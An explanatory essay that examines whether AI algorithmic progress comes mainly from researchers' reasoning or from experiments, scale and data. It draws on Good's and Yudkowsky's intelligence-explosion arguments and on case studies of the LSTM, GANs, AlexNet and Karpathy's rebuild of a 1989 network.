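# The Armchair-Insight Model of Algorithmic Progress in AI

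## What the model claims and how history can test it

"The armchair-insight model" is a descriptive label for the view that better ways of training AI systems come mainly from researchers reasoning their way to them, so the pace of improvement depends on how intelligent the researchers are. Many writers assume something like this view, especially when they forecast what will happen once AI systems do AI research. Others attack it, usually without naming it.

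Strictly defined, an armchair insight is an improvement that someone both finds and recognises as an improvement mainly by reasoning, with little or no experiment. If a researcher thinks of a new method on a walk but needs four hundred trial runs to learn whether it works, the method doesn't qualify, because recognising the improvement depended on experiments.

Whether reasoning or experiments limit algorithmic progress affects what would speed the field up or slow it down. If reasoning is the main limit, more intelligent researchers, human or artificial, would bring faster progress on existing computers, but if experiments are, those researchers would spend much of their time waiting for results.

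### Training, compute and efficiency gains

A neural network is a mathematical function with very many adjustable numbers, called weights. In a language model, the function takes in a stretch of text and gives a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, which measures how bad those probabilities are. The loss on one token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 1/4 gives a loss of ln 4, about 1.39, and a probability of 1/2 gives a loss of about 0.69.

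Gradient descent is the procedure that brings the loss down. For each weight *w*, the computer works out the slope of the loss *L* with respect to that weight and takes a small step downhill:

new *w* = old *w* − η × (∂*L*/∂*w*)

Here η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. The computer repeats this process many thousands of times on fresh examples. The designers choose the architecture, which specifies the operations the function performs, their order, and the weights they use. They also choose the training data, which the network learns from, and the optimiser, which is the exact rule that turns slopes into steps. Most large networks use a more elaborate optimiser than the formula above.

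Researchers measure this arithmetic in FLOP, single arithmetic operations such as one multiplication. A common rule of thumb for language models is six FLOP per weight per token of training data. A network with one billion weights that trains on 20 billion tokens therefore takes about 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP. A chip running at 10^15 FLOP per second would finish in about 33 hours. The same chip would need about 300 years for 10^25 FLOP, roughly the scale of OpenAI's GPT-4, which is why researchers don't casually test ideas at full size.

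Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the compute needed to train a model to a given level of performance, leaving better hardware aside. An innovation's contribution is its compute efficiency gain, the factor by which it cuts the training compute needed for the same performance. If the old recipe needs 10^21 FLOP to reach a loss of 3.0 and the new one needs 4 × 10^20, the gain is 2.5. A laboratory can then train to the same loss with less compute, or it can use the full 10^21 FLOP on the new recipe and get performance that would have needed 2.5 × 10^21 FLOP with the old one. An explainer in Epoch AI's Gradient Updates newsletter gives this larger figure its usual name, "effective compute", which is the efficiency gain times the compute actually used. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) quotes an example in dollars from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, in which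 a twofold gain cuts the cost of reaching a given score on a coding task from $10 million to $5 million.

To measure a gain, researchers train both recipes at several compute budgets, plot performance against compute, and measure the horizontal distance between the two curves. To attribute the gain to one component, they run an ablation, which removes or swaps that component and leaves the rest unchanged. OpenAI made a historical version of this measurement in May 2020. *True Stories of Algorithmic Improvement* reports that matching AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, by then took 44 times less compute than in 2012. Over the same years, Moore's law would have made computation about 11 times cheaper, a separate saving that multiplies the first.

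The curves need not be parallel, because some innovations are scale-dependent, meaning that their gains differ with scale. In one comparison described in Epoch AI's newsletter, the Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, beat the older LSTM architecture by a factor of 6.3 at 10^15 FLOP and by a factor of 26 at 3 × 10^16. A curve can also shift because somebody cleaned up the training data, with no change to the algorithm, and most measurements of "algorithmic progress" include such shifts. The best guess in the newsletter is that overall efficiency improves about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold.

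### The three premises

The armchair-insight model explains this progress with three premises.

1. Good ideas for training AI systems come from reasoning: from mathematics, from analysis of why existing methods fail, from analogy with methods that work elsewhere.
2. Reasoning can also tell good ideas from bad ones before anyone pays for a costly test.
3. More intelligent researchers do both of these things better, by enough that the pace of progress follows their intelligence more than it follows their hardware, their data or their experiment compute (the compute that goes into finding and testing ideas).

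The model depends most on its premise about telling good ideas from bad. Suppose a decisive test of an idea takes *c* FLOP, and a fraction *p* of the ideas researchers test this way work. Each success then takes *c*/*p* FLOP on average. If *c* is 10^21 and *p* is one in fifty, that is 5 × 10^22 FLOP. Researchers who could reason well enough to raise *p* to one in five would need a tenth as much. An armchair insight is the limiting case, where *p* is close to 1 and the test is hardly needed. Having more ideas helps much less. If a field already has thousands of plausible proposals and only experiments can rank them, a cleverer researcher who adds another hundred just gives the field more to test.

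People in the field call skill at making this choice "research taste", and it doesn't clearly support either side. Taste supports the model where it consists of reasoning about why a method should work, but not where it consists of remembering several hundred earlier runs, because that knowledge came from experiments and a brilliant newcomer would not have it.

Some software improvements meet the strict definition. *True Stories of Algorithmic Improvement* describes a translation routine in scikit-learn, a widely used programming library, that counted how often each French word and each English word appeared together in matching sentences. For each of some 900 million word pairs, it searched every sentence in a collection of, say, 100,000. Reordering the loops so that the program looked only at pairs that occur together cut about 90 trillion operations to about 10 million. Someone with pencil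 and paper could establish that both versions produce the same counts and that the second takes about nine million times fewer steps. The essay cites such cases as a reason to find OpenAI's 44-fold figure unsurprising.

However, the comparison with machine learning is weaker than it looks. Reordering the loops leaves the answer unchanged, but a new architecture produces a different trained network, and researchers have rarely been able to work out on paper whether that network predicts text better. The closest AI equivalents of the loop swap are tricks that run the same training arithmetic faster on a given chip. These save money without lowering the FLOP count, but *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that their gains are limited because no program can use more than 100% of a chip.

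### From Good to Yudkowsky

The model's importance comes from an argument older than modern machine learning. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good published "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine", which History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* treats as the origin of the technological singularity concept. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Since "the design of machines is one of these intellectual activities", such a machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

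Good's argument depends on classing design as an intellectual activity. Design is one, but if designing a better machine also takes a year of measurements, then surpassing every human in intellect does not by itself produce the better machine. The philosopher David Chalmers later isolated the assumption as a "proportionality thesis", which holds that an increase in a system's intelligence brings a corresponding increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) quotes both passages and asks how much further a mind improves when it uses its gains in ability to improve itself again. Others have since built formal models of research output to answer this question. Yudkowsky expected returns on better algorithms to dominate and faster chips to matter much less.

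In the same paper, Yudkowsky argued in 2013 that progress in theoretical mathematics depended almost wholly on how fast mathematicians think, whereas high-energy physicists had to wait for particle accelerators. Astronomers who thought twice as fast might still be held back by limited telescope time. As a rough test, he suggests that thinking is the bottleneck if a laboratory shuts down overnight so that its staff can sleep, and that the instrument is the bottleneck if every minute of its time is booked.

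By that test, machine learning is now closer to astronomy, since AI companies try to keep their chips busy around the clock. The test is crude, though, because a busy cluster may be running badly chosen experiments. Forethought, a research organisation, interviewed AI researchers for *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* The researchers thought compute for experiments would probably be a bottleneck even with abundant artificial labour, but that better design and prioritisation could yield significantly more insight from the same compute. Their guesses for how much AI progress would speed up overall ranged from 2 to 20 times.

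### A claim about the past and a claim about the future

The model's name is used for two different claims. The historical claim is that people made past progress in AI by reasoning their way to the methods that mattered. The forward-looking claim is that a mind far above human level could make progress this way, even if humans never did. Someone can give up the historical claim and still hold the forward-looking one, and most of the arguments for doing so are in Yudkowsky's writing.

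The boldest claim is in the short story *That Alien Message* (2008). A human civilisation with an average IQ of 140 watches stars flicker in a code of about 4.2 million bits, which turns out to be a picture. Two more pictures arrive at ten-year intervals, and by the third the physicists have a good but incomplete theory of the universe shown in them. Yudkowsky's moral is that even Einstein made very poor use of the available evidence. He adds that a superintelligence with a webcam would have general relativity among its hypotheses by the third frame of a falling apple.

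*Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023) questions that last sentence. Yudkowsky claims only that general relativity would be under consideration, perhaps ranked behind Newton's mechanics. The webcam frames could not move it ahead of Newton's, because near the Earth's surface the relativistic corrections are about one part in a billion, far too small for a webcam to resolve. So the example is about having ideas, and doesn't support the premise that reasoning can pick out the right one.

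The story does address selection elsewhere, through information theory. On average, one bit of evidence eliminates at most half of the remaining possibilities. Finding the one working method among a thousand equally plausible ones therefore takes at least about ten bits (2^10 is 1,024), a tiny amount compared with the records that AI laboratories already hold. But those bits have to bear on which method works. Whether a superintelligence could do without new training runs depends on how much it could learn about a new method at a new scale from old runs that used other methods at smaller scales. Nobody knows how much that is, and this is probably the deepest disagreement about the forward-looking claim.

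Yudkowsky and Nate Soares add a different argument on the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, under the heading *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*. Software engineers experiment constantly because experiments are cheap, while builders of space probes spend a long time getting the design exactly right because every trial is very expensive. If machine-learning researchers behave like the software engineers, their history of trial and error may reflect how cheap experiments were rather than how necessary they were. This is a fair warning against assuming that the future will resemble the past. The argument is weaker for the largest training runs, because companies still prepare for them with series of smaller runs even though they cost many millions of dollars. Probe designers can also reason from Newton's laws, and machine learning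 has no theory of comparable reach.

How much superhuman reasoning could improve AI algorithms depends on how many improvements are left to find. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* describes two views. The first is that people working on a machine-learning problem quickly get close to the best efficiency possible with their data and hardware, and stay there until somebody changes the problem. The second is that there are a great many improvements, together worth orders of magnitude, that would take thousands of person-years to discover. The essay leans toward the first view based on the record of language models, but calls its own reading of that record "a big 'if'". If that reading is right, superhuman reasoning would run out of improvements to present methods fairly soon, though a wholly new approach to AI could still offer plenty.

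### The rival explanations

Matthew Barnett's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* (Epoch AI, 2023) lists three possible ultimate sources of algorithmic progress. The first, "theoretical insights, which can be quickly adopted to improve performance", is the closest to the armchair-insight model. The second is "insights whose adoption is enabled by scale", because some algorithms perform badly on slow hardware and become useful only once the hardware has grown. The third is "experimentation in new algorithms", because testing all the reasonable candidates may take a lot of compute.

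In several areas of computing, including chess engines and programs for solving logic problems, better algorithms have contributed about as much to progress as better hardware. Barnett argues that theoretical insight explains this pattern less well than the alternatives do. The match would be a coincidence if algorithms came from pure thought, but it would be expected if they depended on hardware, either because ideas can't be used until hardware improves or because experiments require computing power. Barnett credits the point to the economist Robin Hanson and recommends accepting the conclusion "only tentatively".

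In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion of *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI*, a commenter objected that a third factor, such as economic growth or the speed at which researchers communicate, might drive both hardware and algorithmic progress. Barnett replied that such a factor should have made other technologies improve at the same rate, but it had not. The reply is reasonable, but the evidence that the two rates match is weaker than the exchange suggests. According to Epoch AI's newsletter, the error bars on published estimates of software progress in language models run from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year, a range so wide that almost any rate of hardware progress would count as a match.

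The same commenter made a better point with the history of flight. The Wright brothers beat Ader, Maxim and Langley, who had put more emphasis on engine power and less on the theory of flight, although the appearance of aeroplanes soon after engines became powerful enough suggests that hardware mattered too. Barnett agreed that both theory and hardware are necessary but held that compute is the one in short supply. He added that the theories behind deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks) are "famously pretty shallow".

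Barnett's list leaves out data because the article counts it as a separate input. Better data is still a rival explanation, since it shifts the same curves. Beren Millidge makes this case in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), comparing current practice to the expert systems of an earlier era, when companies paid specialists to help write their knowledge into programs by hand. Now the specialists write examples and the network imitates them. Producing good data takes hard thinking, but that thinking is spread over thousands of people who know medicine or law, and a more brilliant AI researcher is no substitute for them.

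These rival explanations dispute different parts of the model. People who think experiments set the pace can accept that ideas come from reasoning but deny that reasoning can rank them. Epoch AI's newsletter quotes Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, describing software innovations that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". If practitioners at that level cannot predict which ideas will survive, *p* is low and someone has to pay for the tests. The hardware explanation is compatible even with reasoning that ranks ideas correctly, since an idea can be known to be sound and still be useless for twenty years. *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a summary of work at MIT FutureTech, gives this explanation some quantitative support. It attributes most of the past decade's efficiency gains in pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training,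 to scale-dependent innovations. The data explanation mostly concerns what counts as algorithmic progress, since it holds that much of what looks like better algorithms came from data instead.

A single innovation can fit more than one explanation. Someone might derive a method in an armchair, see it fail on the hardware of the day, and be proved right a generation later. Asking the same questions about each innovation is therefore more informative than sorting innovations into categories.

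### Five questions for each case

| Question | Answer that favours the armchair-insight model | Answer that favours a rival |
|---|---|---|
| Did somebody derive the idea or stumble on it? | An argument came first and led to the method | Tinkering came first, and the explanation later or never |
| Did anyone foresee its success? | The inventors expected it to work, and roughly how well | The result surprised them, or they had equal hopes for ideas that failed |
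| What did it cost to confirm? | A few small runs | Many runs, or runs near the largest scale of the day |
| Could a cleverer person have had it years earlier? | Yes, only the idea was missing | No, the hardware, the data or some earlier result was missing |
| How large was the gain? | Large, for the ideas that came from reasoning | Small for those ideas, and large for the products of testing, scale or data |

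None of these questions is easy to answer from published papers. Papers usually present the argument before the experiments, whichever came first, so a published derivation is weak evidence that the idea came from it. Dated notes, earlier drafts and later recollections are better evidence, though people tend to remember their own reasoning as better than it was. Foresight is similarly hard to judge, because successful ideas leave a record of confident reasoning, while failed ideas that were just as well reasoned mostly leave none. As the *c*/*p* calculation shows, the cost of confirmation should include those failures, but companies seldom publish them.

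The question about a cleverer person can have different implications for the model's historical and forward-looking claims. Suppose a method would have run well on the computers of 1995, but nobody thought of it until 2015. The delay counts against the historical claim, since able people reasoned for twenty years without finding the method, but it gives some support to the forward-looking claim, since a better reasoner might have found it. If instead the method would have failed any test that 1995 hardware could run, a cleverer person might have had the idea but would have had to keep believing in it against the evidence.

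The size of each gain matters because a handful of innovations may outweigh all the others. In the passage quoted earlier, Amodei says that frontier companies regularly find small gains of about 1.2 times, sometimes medium gains of about 2 times, and once in a while very large gains of about 10 times. Because gains multiply, they should be compared by their logarithms, so one tenfold gain equals about 12.6 of the small ones (ln 10 / ln 1.2). Suppose researchers reasoned their way to 20 small gains, which together give about a 38-fold improvement, and stumbled on three tenfold gains, which together give a 1,000-fold improvement. That history would count against the model, even though reasoning produced 20 of the 23 innovations.

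## The LSTM and generative adversarial networks: methods found by reasoning

Two of the best-known inventions in deep learning come close to being armchair insights. Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published the LSTM (long short-term memory), a network for processing sequences, in 1997. Ian Goodfellow thought of the generative adversarial network (GAN), a method for producing realistic images, during an argument in a Montreal bar in 2014. In both cases the reasoning came before the method, and small training runs were enough to show that the method worked.

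### Why recurrent networks forgot

A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time. At each step its units, the small functions that make up the network, receive the new item and their own outputs from the previous step. In principle the network can carry information forward indefinitely, but the recurrent networks of the early 1990s often failed to connect events more than about ten steps apart. Hochreiter worked out why in his 1991 diploma thesis, as his supervisor, Schmidhuber, told Serious Science.

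Training has to establish how an error at the end of a sequence depends on what the network did near the beginning. To do this, the computer passes an error signal backwards through the steps. Take a single unit connected only to itself, with weight *w* and activation function *f* (the function that turns the unit's total input into its output). Each step back multiplies the signal by *w* × *f*′, where *f*′ is the slope of *f* at that point. If that factor stays the same, then after *q* steps the signal has changed by

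(*w* × *f*′)^*q*

With a factor of 0.9, a signal that travels back 100 steps shrinks to 0.9^100, about 0.000027 of its original size, and the network learns almost nothing from the early event. With a factor of 1.1, the signal grows to 1.1^100, about 13,800 times its original size, and the weights swing wildly. Researchers call these the vanishing and exploding gradient problems.

The error signal usually vanished because most networks then used the logistic function, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1 and has a slope of at most 0.25. With a weight of 1, ten steps weaken the signal more than a millionfold. A network with many units has many backward paths, but *Long Short-Term Memory* (Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, 1997) shows that the total signal across them still shrinks exponentially if every weight in a network of *n* units is smaller than 4/*n*.

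The same analysis shows why two obvious fixes fail. Larger weights don't help in general, because they push the unit onto the flat part of the logistic curve, where the slope falls faster than the weight grows. A higher learning rate doesn't help either, because it amplifies the signals from recent and distant events equally and leaves their ratio unchanged. Reasoning ruled out these bad ideas before anyone tested them, as the model's second premise requires.

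### From the diagnosis to the memory cell

If the signal is to survive any number of steps, the factor has to be exactly one:

*w* × *f*′ = 1

For this to hold whatever the input, the slope of *f* must be constant, so *f* must be a straight line. The simplest choice is *f*(*x*) = *x* with *w* = 1. Such a unit passes its value to itself unchanged at every step, and error signals travel back through it unchanged too. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber called it the "constant error carrousel", and it is the core of the LSTM.

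A bare unit of this kind runs into trouble as soon as other units connect to it. The same incoming weight has to let a relevant item in and keep later, irrelevant items out, so training pulls it in opposite directions. The outgoing weight has the same difficulty, since it must deliver the stored value at the right moment and otherwise leave the rest of the network alone. The cure is a pair of gates, extra units that output numbers between 0 and 1 and multiply whatever passes through them. If *s* is the stored value, *g* the new input, *i* the input gate and *o* the output gate, then

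*s*(*t*) = *s*(*t*−1) + *i*(*t*) × *g*(*t*)

output(*t*) = *o*(*t*) × *h*(*s*(*t*))

where *h* is another activation function. With the input gate near 0, the cell keeps its contents. The network learns from the data when to open each gate.

The diagnosis predates the paper by six years, so nobody added it afterwards to justify the method. It is less clear whether the gates came from reasoning alone. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber cite earlier work in which the cell without gates worked only on simple problems, so they may have added the gates partly because they had seen it fail.

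Identifying the problem also did not determine its solution. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues published a very similar analysis in 1994 but investigated different remedies, including simulated annealing and random search, which look for good weights without relying on the error signal. In 1993, Sun and colleagues used a unit that added new input to its old value, much like the carrousel, but without gates the new input tended to corrupt what the unit had stored. Several able groups were reasoning about the same problem, and one found the combination that worked.

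The tests were small. In one task, the first symbol of a sequence determined the last, and the network had to remember it across a fixed delay. The experimenters compared the LSTM with two standard ways of training ordinary recurrent networks, real-time recurrent learning and backpropagation through time, and with the "chunker", an earlier method of Schmidhuber's. Each result is an average over 18 trials, which they stopped at 5 million sequences.

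| Method | Delay in steps | Successful trials | Sequences needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time recurrent learning (best setting) | 4 | 78% | 1,043,000 |
| Real-time recurrent learning | 10 | 0% | – |
| Backpropagation through time | 100 | 0% | – |
| Chunker | 100 | 33% | 32,400 |
| LSTM | 100 | 100% | 5,040 |

On harder tasks, the LSTM bridged gaps of 1,000 steps. Standard methods failed here even after about a thousand times as much training as the LSTM needed, but the test was designed to expose their defect, so the ratio doesn't indicate how much the LSTM would gain on speech or text. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber had found that randomly guessing weights solved many existing benchmarks faster than the published algorithms did, so they mostly chose problems on which guessing was hopeless. They also chose their network layouts "quite arbitrarily", so the LSTM's success didn't depend on a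 long search for the right settings.

A successful run at a delay of 100 took roughly 3 × 10^10 FLOP, by the rule of thumb of six FLOP per weight per item. A machine doing a million operations a second would have finished it overnight. The mathematics is first-year calculus. A cleverer person could probably have invented the LSTM in the late 1980s, as the armchair-insight model would predict for an important method.

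### What later work added to the LSTM

The 1997 cell had no way of emptying itself. Its inventors knew that the stored value could drift until the error signal vanished again, and they countered this by starting training with the input gate nearly closed. Their experiments gave little occasion to notice a deeper problem, because the program reset the network after every sequence. A continuous stream has no such breaks. By 2000 Felix Gers and colleagues had added a forget gate *f*(*t*), which multiplies the old contents:

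*s*(*t*) = *f*(*t*) × *s*(*t*−1) + *i*(*t*) × *g*(*t*)

This drops the strict condition that the derivation began with. The factor is now one only when the network sets the forget gate to one, and a gate stuck at 0.9 would make the signal vanish again, as in the example above.

Greff, Srivastava and colleagues (2015), in *LSTM*, measured how much each part of an LSTM contributes to its performance. They compared the version most people used by then with eight variants, each with a single change, such as removing one gate. They trained all nine on speech recognition, handwriting recognition and the prediction of Bach chorales. For each version and task, they searched at random for good hyperparameters, the settings (such as the learning rate) that designers fix before training. The searches took 5,400 runs, an average of 200 for each combination, and about 15 years of processor time.

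None of the eight changes improved significantly on the standard design. The most critical parts were the forget gate and the output activation function *h*. Even the people who understood the LSTM best could not reliably tell by thinking which of its details mattered. The original derivation included *h* but not the forget gate. Gers and Schmidhuber left *h* out in 2000 because nothing suggested it was essential on the tasks people had tried. In the same work they added "peephole" connections from the cell to its gates, arguing that a cell needs them to learn precise timing. The argument was sensible, but Greff and colleagues did not single out peepholes as critical.

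Later work makes it less likely that reasoning had brought the design close to the best possible, even though all eight variants failed. Greff and colleagues had not tried a cell with only a forget gate. *The unreasonable effectiveness of the forget gate* (2018) reports that such a cell works on a wide range of datasets if the biases (constants added to each unit's input) start at suitable values. The two gates that Hochreiter and Schmidhuber had argued for were apparently one of several workable arrangements.

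All of these versions still keep a stored value that is multiplied at each step by a number at or near one. That core came almost entirely from reasoning, and so did most of what was new in 1997. Reasoning produced perhaps half of the LSTM that became a standard tool in the 2010s, before the Transformer displaced it in language modelling. The rest came from the forget gate, a more exact training procedure, good starting values and a lot of tuning.

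### A game between two networks

A generative model learns from a collection of examples, say photographs of faces, to produce new examples of the same kind. A GAN does this with two networks. The generator *G* turns a list of random numbers *z* into an image *G*(*z*). The discriminator *D* looks at an image *x* and gives a probability *D*(*x*) that it is a real photograph. The two networks play for a single quantity, which the discriminator tries to raise and the generator tries to lower:

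*V* = average of ln *D*(*x*) over real images + average of ln(1 − *D*(*G*(*z*))) over generated images

If the discriminator gives real photographs 0.9 and fakes 0.2, *V* is ln 0.9 + ln 0.8, about −0.33. If it can't tell them apart and gives every image 0.5, *V* is 2 × ln 0.5, about −1.39.

A short argument shows that the game should end with the generator matching the distribution of real images. If an image appears with frequency *p* among real photographs and *q* among generated ones, the discriminator's best answer for it is *p*/(*p* + *q*), so an image three times as common among the real ones should get 0.75. When the two distributions match, *p* equals *q* for every image and the best answer is always one half. Any mismatch lets the discriminator do better than chance, which raises *V* above −1.39, the lowest value the generator can reach against the best discriminator.

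One can also use calculus to find a flaw in the generator's objective and a way to fix it. Early in training the fakes are poor, and the discriminator may give them a 0.01 probability of being real. The slope of ln(1 − *D*) with respect to the discriminator's raw score is then only 0.01 in size, so the generator gets hardly any signal. If the generator is instead trained to raise ln *D*(*G*(*z*)), the slope is 0.99, about a hundred times larger. This version, the non-saturating GAN, was already in the 2014 paper.

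### One evening in Montreal

Goodfellow described the invention to Bauman (2025) in *Ian Goodfellow on Inventing GANs*. At a going-away party, fellow students asked him for help with a program that would judge generated images by their statistics: average brightness, then correlations between pairs of pixels, then products of three pixels. Goodfellow explained that no graphics card could hold all the triplets. (An image of 1,000 pixels has about 166 million.) He suggested letting a second neural network learn a thousand or so useful features instead. The students objected that training one network was hard enough without training another inside the loop.

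Goodfellow went home, took code from an earlier paper, turned a copy of the discriminator upside down to make a generator, and added a few lines to reverse the learning signal. He trained it on MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits. It produced recognisable digits in two minutes, and he was done about an hour after coming home. (MIT Technology Review has him coding "into the early hours", but agrees that the program worked the first time.)

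Goodfellow's recollections give different impressions of how far he foresaw this. In *Ian Goodfellow Interview* he remembers telling his friends "I swear it'll work" and believing it strongly enough to test it that night. He told Bauman that he had been "incredibly lucky", since he had copied every setting from the earlier paper and a new network often needs dozens of combinations before it does anything reasonable. The accounts are compatible, because he could have been confident of the principle and lucky with the settings, which no argument in the bar could have supplied. He had also spent most of his doctorate on rival generative methods and knew their weaknesses from practice, so some of the judgement he brought to the bar was research taste developed through earlier experiments.

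Goodfellow's friends were also specialists, but they reasoned their way to the opposite conclusion, and it took a two-minute run to settle the disagreement. Goodfellow now calls their objection fair and says it is a large part of why simpler methods later replaced GANs.

### Did GANs work the first time?

The story was later used as evidence in a dispute about AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. In 2018 Yudkowsky was arguing with the researcher Paul Christiano, who hoped to build trustworthy AI in stages, with each system helping to train the next. Yudkowsky thought schemes that complicated never work without long repair. If they did, he wrote, GANs would have worked on the first try and become stable within six months. Christiano replied that, by Goodfellow's account, GANs had worked on the first night, and that they were unstable in about the ways one would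 expect on paper. In 2023 Quintin Pope, another alignment researcher, cited the exchange as a sign that Yudkowsky was poorly calibrated about what is hard in machine learning.

Matthew Gray, replying to Pope, accepted the point against Yudkowsky but had heard rumours that many people had tried similar ideas and failed. He found it more believable that Goodfellow was unusually good at this than that GANs were easy. Rumours are weak evidence, and although unrecorded failures would lower *p*, the share of tested ideas that work, this test was so quick that a low *p* would hardly matter. Even if only one idea in fifty worked, testing fifty at two minutes each would take under two hours of computing, plus the time to write the code. The night in Montreal is therefore good evidence that reasoning can find a new method, but it only weakly supports the claim that reasoning can replace tests that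 need a lot of computing.

Pope's correction also addresses only half of what Yudkowsky wrote. GANs did work at once, but they were still far from stable six months later. Christiano could call this instability predictable because gradient descent may not reach a game's ideal end point even when one provably exists. In a toy example, one player controls *x* and wants to make the product *xy* small, while the other controls *y* and wants to make it large. The balance point is *x* = *y* = 0. If both players take a gradient step of size η at the same moment, the new values are *x* − η*y* and *y* + η*x*, and the squared distance from the balance point grows by a factor of 1 + η². With η at 0.1, the players are 64% further away after 100 steps.

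Goodfellow says the first high-quality follow-up, LAPGAN, came about a year after his paper, and that GANs really took off with DCGAN in November 2015. Researchers kept proposing new objectives and training tricks for years, many with a mathematical argument for why they should make training more stable.

### Testing the variants against each other

Lucic, Kurach and colleagues (2017), in *Are GANs Created Equal?*, ran the same tests on some of the leading variants at Google Brain. With enough hyperparameter tuning and enough restarts from new random weights, most of them reached similar scores, and none consistently beat the non-saturating GAN of 2014. They concluded that reported improvements may have come more from larger computing budgets and more tuning than from better algorithms. This result is awkward for the third premise, because capable people had spent three years producing many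 reasoned improvements whose advantage largely disappeared under equal conditions.

A possible defence is that scores on photographs are a poor measure, since nobody knows the true distribution of photographs. In *Evaluating Generative Adversarial Networks on Explicitly Parameterized Distributions*, O'Brien, Groh and Dubey (2018) avoided this problem by using artificial data from six distributions they had specified. They compared 16 variants and varied the number of dimensions and the amount of training data. The ranking depended on the measure of quality, and quite different settings could yield a "best" result. But some variants tolerated changes of setting better than others. This is an advantage because a method that works at most settings needs less compute for experiments, and a comparison of best scores after heavy tuning would miss it. Some of the reasoning about stability may have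 helped in this way.

The idea behind GANs, including the repaired objective that later variants could not consistently beat, came almost entirely from reasoning. Reasoning explains much less of the progress from the small, crude pictures of 2014 to the convincing artificial faces of 2019. Most of that progress probably came from larger networks, better architectures and tuning, and the comparison by Lucic and colleagues suggests that new theories of the game contributed little.

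## Image recognition in 2012 and reasoning models in 2024: ideas that waited for scale

The LSTM and the first GAN needed so little computing that their inventors could test them almost immediately. By contrast, AlexNet, the network that transformed image recognition in 2012, relied mostly on methods that were more than twenty years old. The reasoning models of 2024, language models that write out long stretches of working before they answer, also combined existing ideas. A defender of the armchair-insight model has to explain why these systems did not succeed earlier, when most of the ideas behind them were already available.

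### What AlexNet inherited and what it added

AlexNet was a convolutional network trained with backpropagation. A convolutional network slides small filters across an image and uses the same weights at every position, so a filter that learns to detect an edge in one corner can detect it anywhere. Backpropagation, which several people discovered independently, finds the slope of the loss for every weight by passing error signals back through the layers. Yann LeCun and colleagues had used both in 1989 to train a network to read handwritten digits from postal codes.

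In the 2012 ImageNet contest, programs had to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. A program made an error if the right label was not among its five best guesses. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton won with an error rate of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up, according to *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017), a reprint of their original paper. They averaged the predictions of seven networks to get this result. A single network had an error rate of 18.2%, which would still have won.

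The most important additions made a large network practical to train. The team took an activation function called ReLU from a 2010 paper by Nair and Hinton. ReLU passes positive inputs through unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Its slope is 1 for every positive input, so it avoids the flat stretches that weakened error signals in older networks. In a test on smaller images, a network with ReLUs reached a given training error six times faster than one with a standard activation function. Krizhevsky and colleagues write that they could not have experimented with such large networks without ReLUs. They also used dropout, then a recent technique from Hinton's group. It switches off a random half of the units in certain layers at each training step, so that units can't rely too heavily on one another. Other refinements contributed less. Normalising the outputs of neighbouring filters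 lowered the error rate by 1.2 percentage points, and a change in how the network summarised neighbouring outputs lowered it by 0.3.

The team wrote fast code for convolutions and trained the network for five to six days on two consumer graphics processors, chips designed for video games. The size of the network depended mainly on the memory of these chips and how long the team was willing to train it. ImageNet supplied 1.2 million labelled photographs, whereas earlier collections typically had tens of thousands. The 2017 epilogue calls the dataset "the essential missing ingredient". Even 1.2 million images were too few for a network with 60 million weights, so the team made more by shifting and mirroring them.

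ImageNet appeared in 2009 and the graphics card AlexNet used in late 2010, so AlexNet arrived about two years after the last of its main ingredients. If those ingredients were necessary, a more brilliant researcher could have achieved the result at most about two years earlier. Achieving it much earlier than that would have required doing without them or producing them sooner.

### Rebuilding a network from 1989

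In 2022 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tested how much a researcher with modern knowledge could have achieved in 1989. He rebuilt LeCun's digit reader, which had only 9,760 weights, then improved it while keeping its size fixed. The original images no longer seem to exist, so he made a substitute set from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Training had taken three days on a 1989 workstation but took 90 seconds on Karpathy's laptop.

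| Version | Training images | Error on test images |
|---|---|---|
| LeCun's original result | 7,291 | 5.00% |
| Karpathy's reconstruction | 7,291 | 4.09% |
| With a modern loss and optimiser | 7,291 | 3.59% |
| With shifted copies of the images as well | 7,291 | 2.19% |
| With dropout and ReLU as well | 7,291 | 1.59% |
| Reconstruction with more data only | 50,000 | 2.74% |
| All modern techniques and more data | 50,000 | 1.25% |

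Modern techniques removed about 60% of the errors, and seven times as much data removed about a third. After that, Karpathy ran out of changes that helped. A miniature version of a newer architecture, the vision transformer, did worse than the old design, and many of the best-known inventions since 1989 matter only in much larger networks. Karpathy concluded that in 1989 he would soon have needed a bigger computer. In *Nature of progress in Deep Learning*, a later comment on the exercise, he writes that progress had for decades been "upper bounded by the computing infrastructure and the software ecosystem". He gives much of the credit for AlexNet to the thousands of engineers behind faster chips, bigger hard drives, image search and the online labour market that labelled ImageNet, and says Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton did the "final assembly".

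The arithmetic supports Karpathy's conclusion about large networks. Training the 1989 network took about 6 × 10^10 FLOP, and training one AlexNet took about 5 × 10^17, roughly seven million times as much. LeCun's workstation would have needed roughly 60,000 years to train AlexNet.

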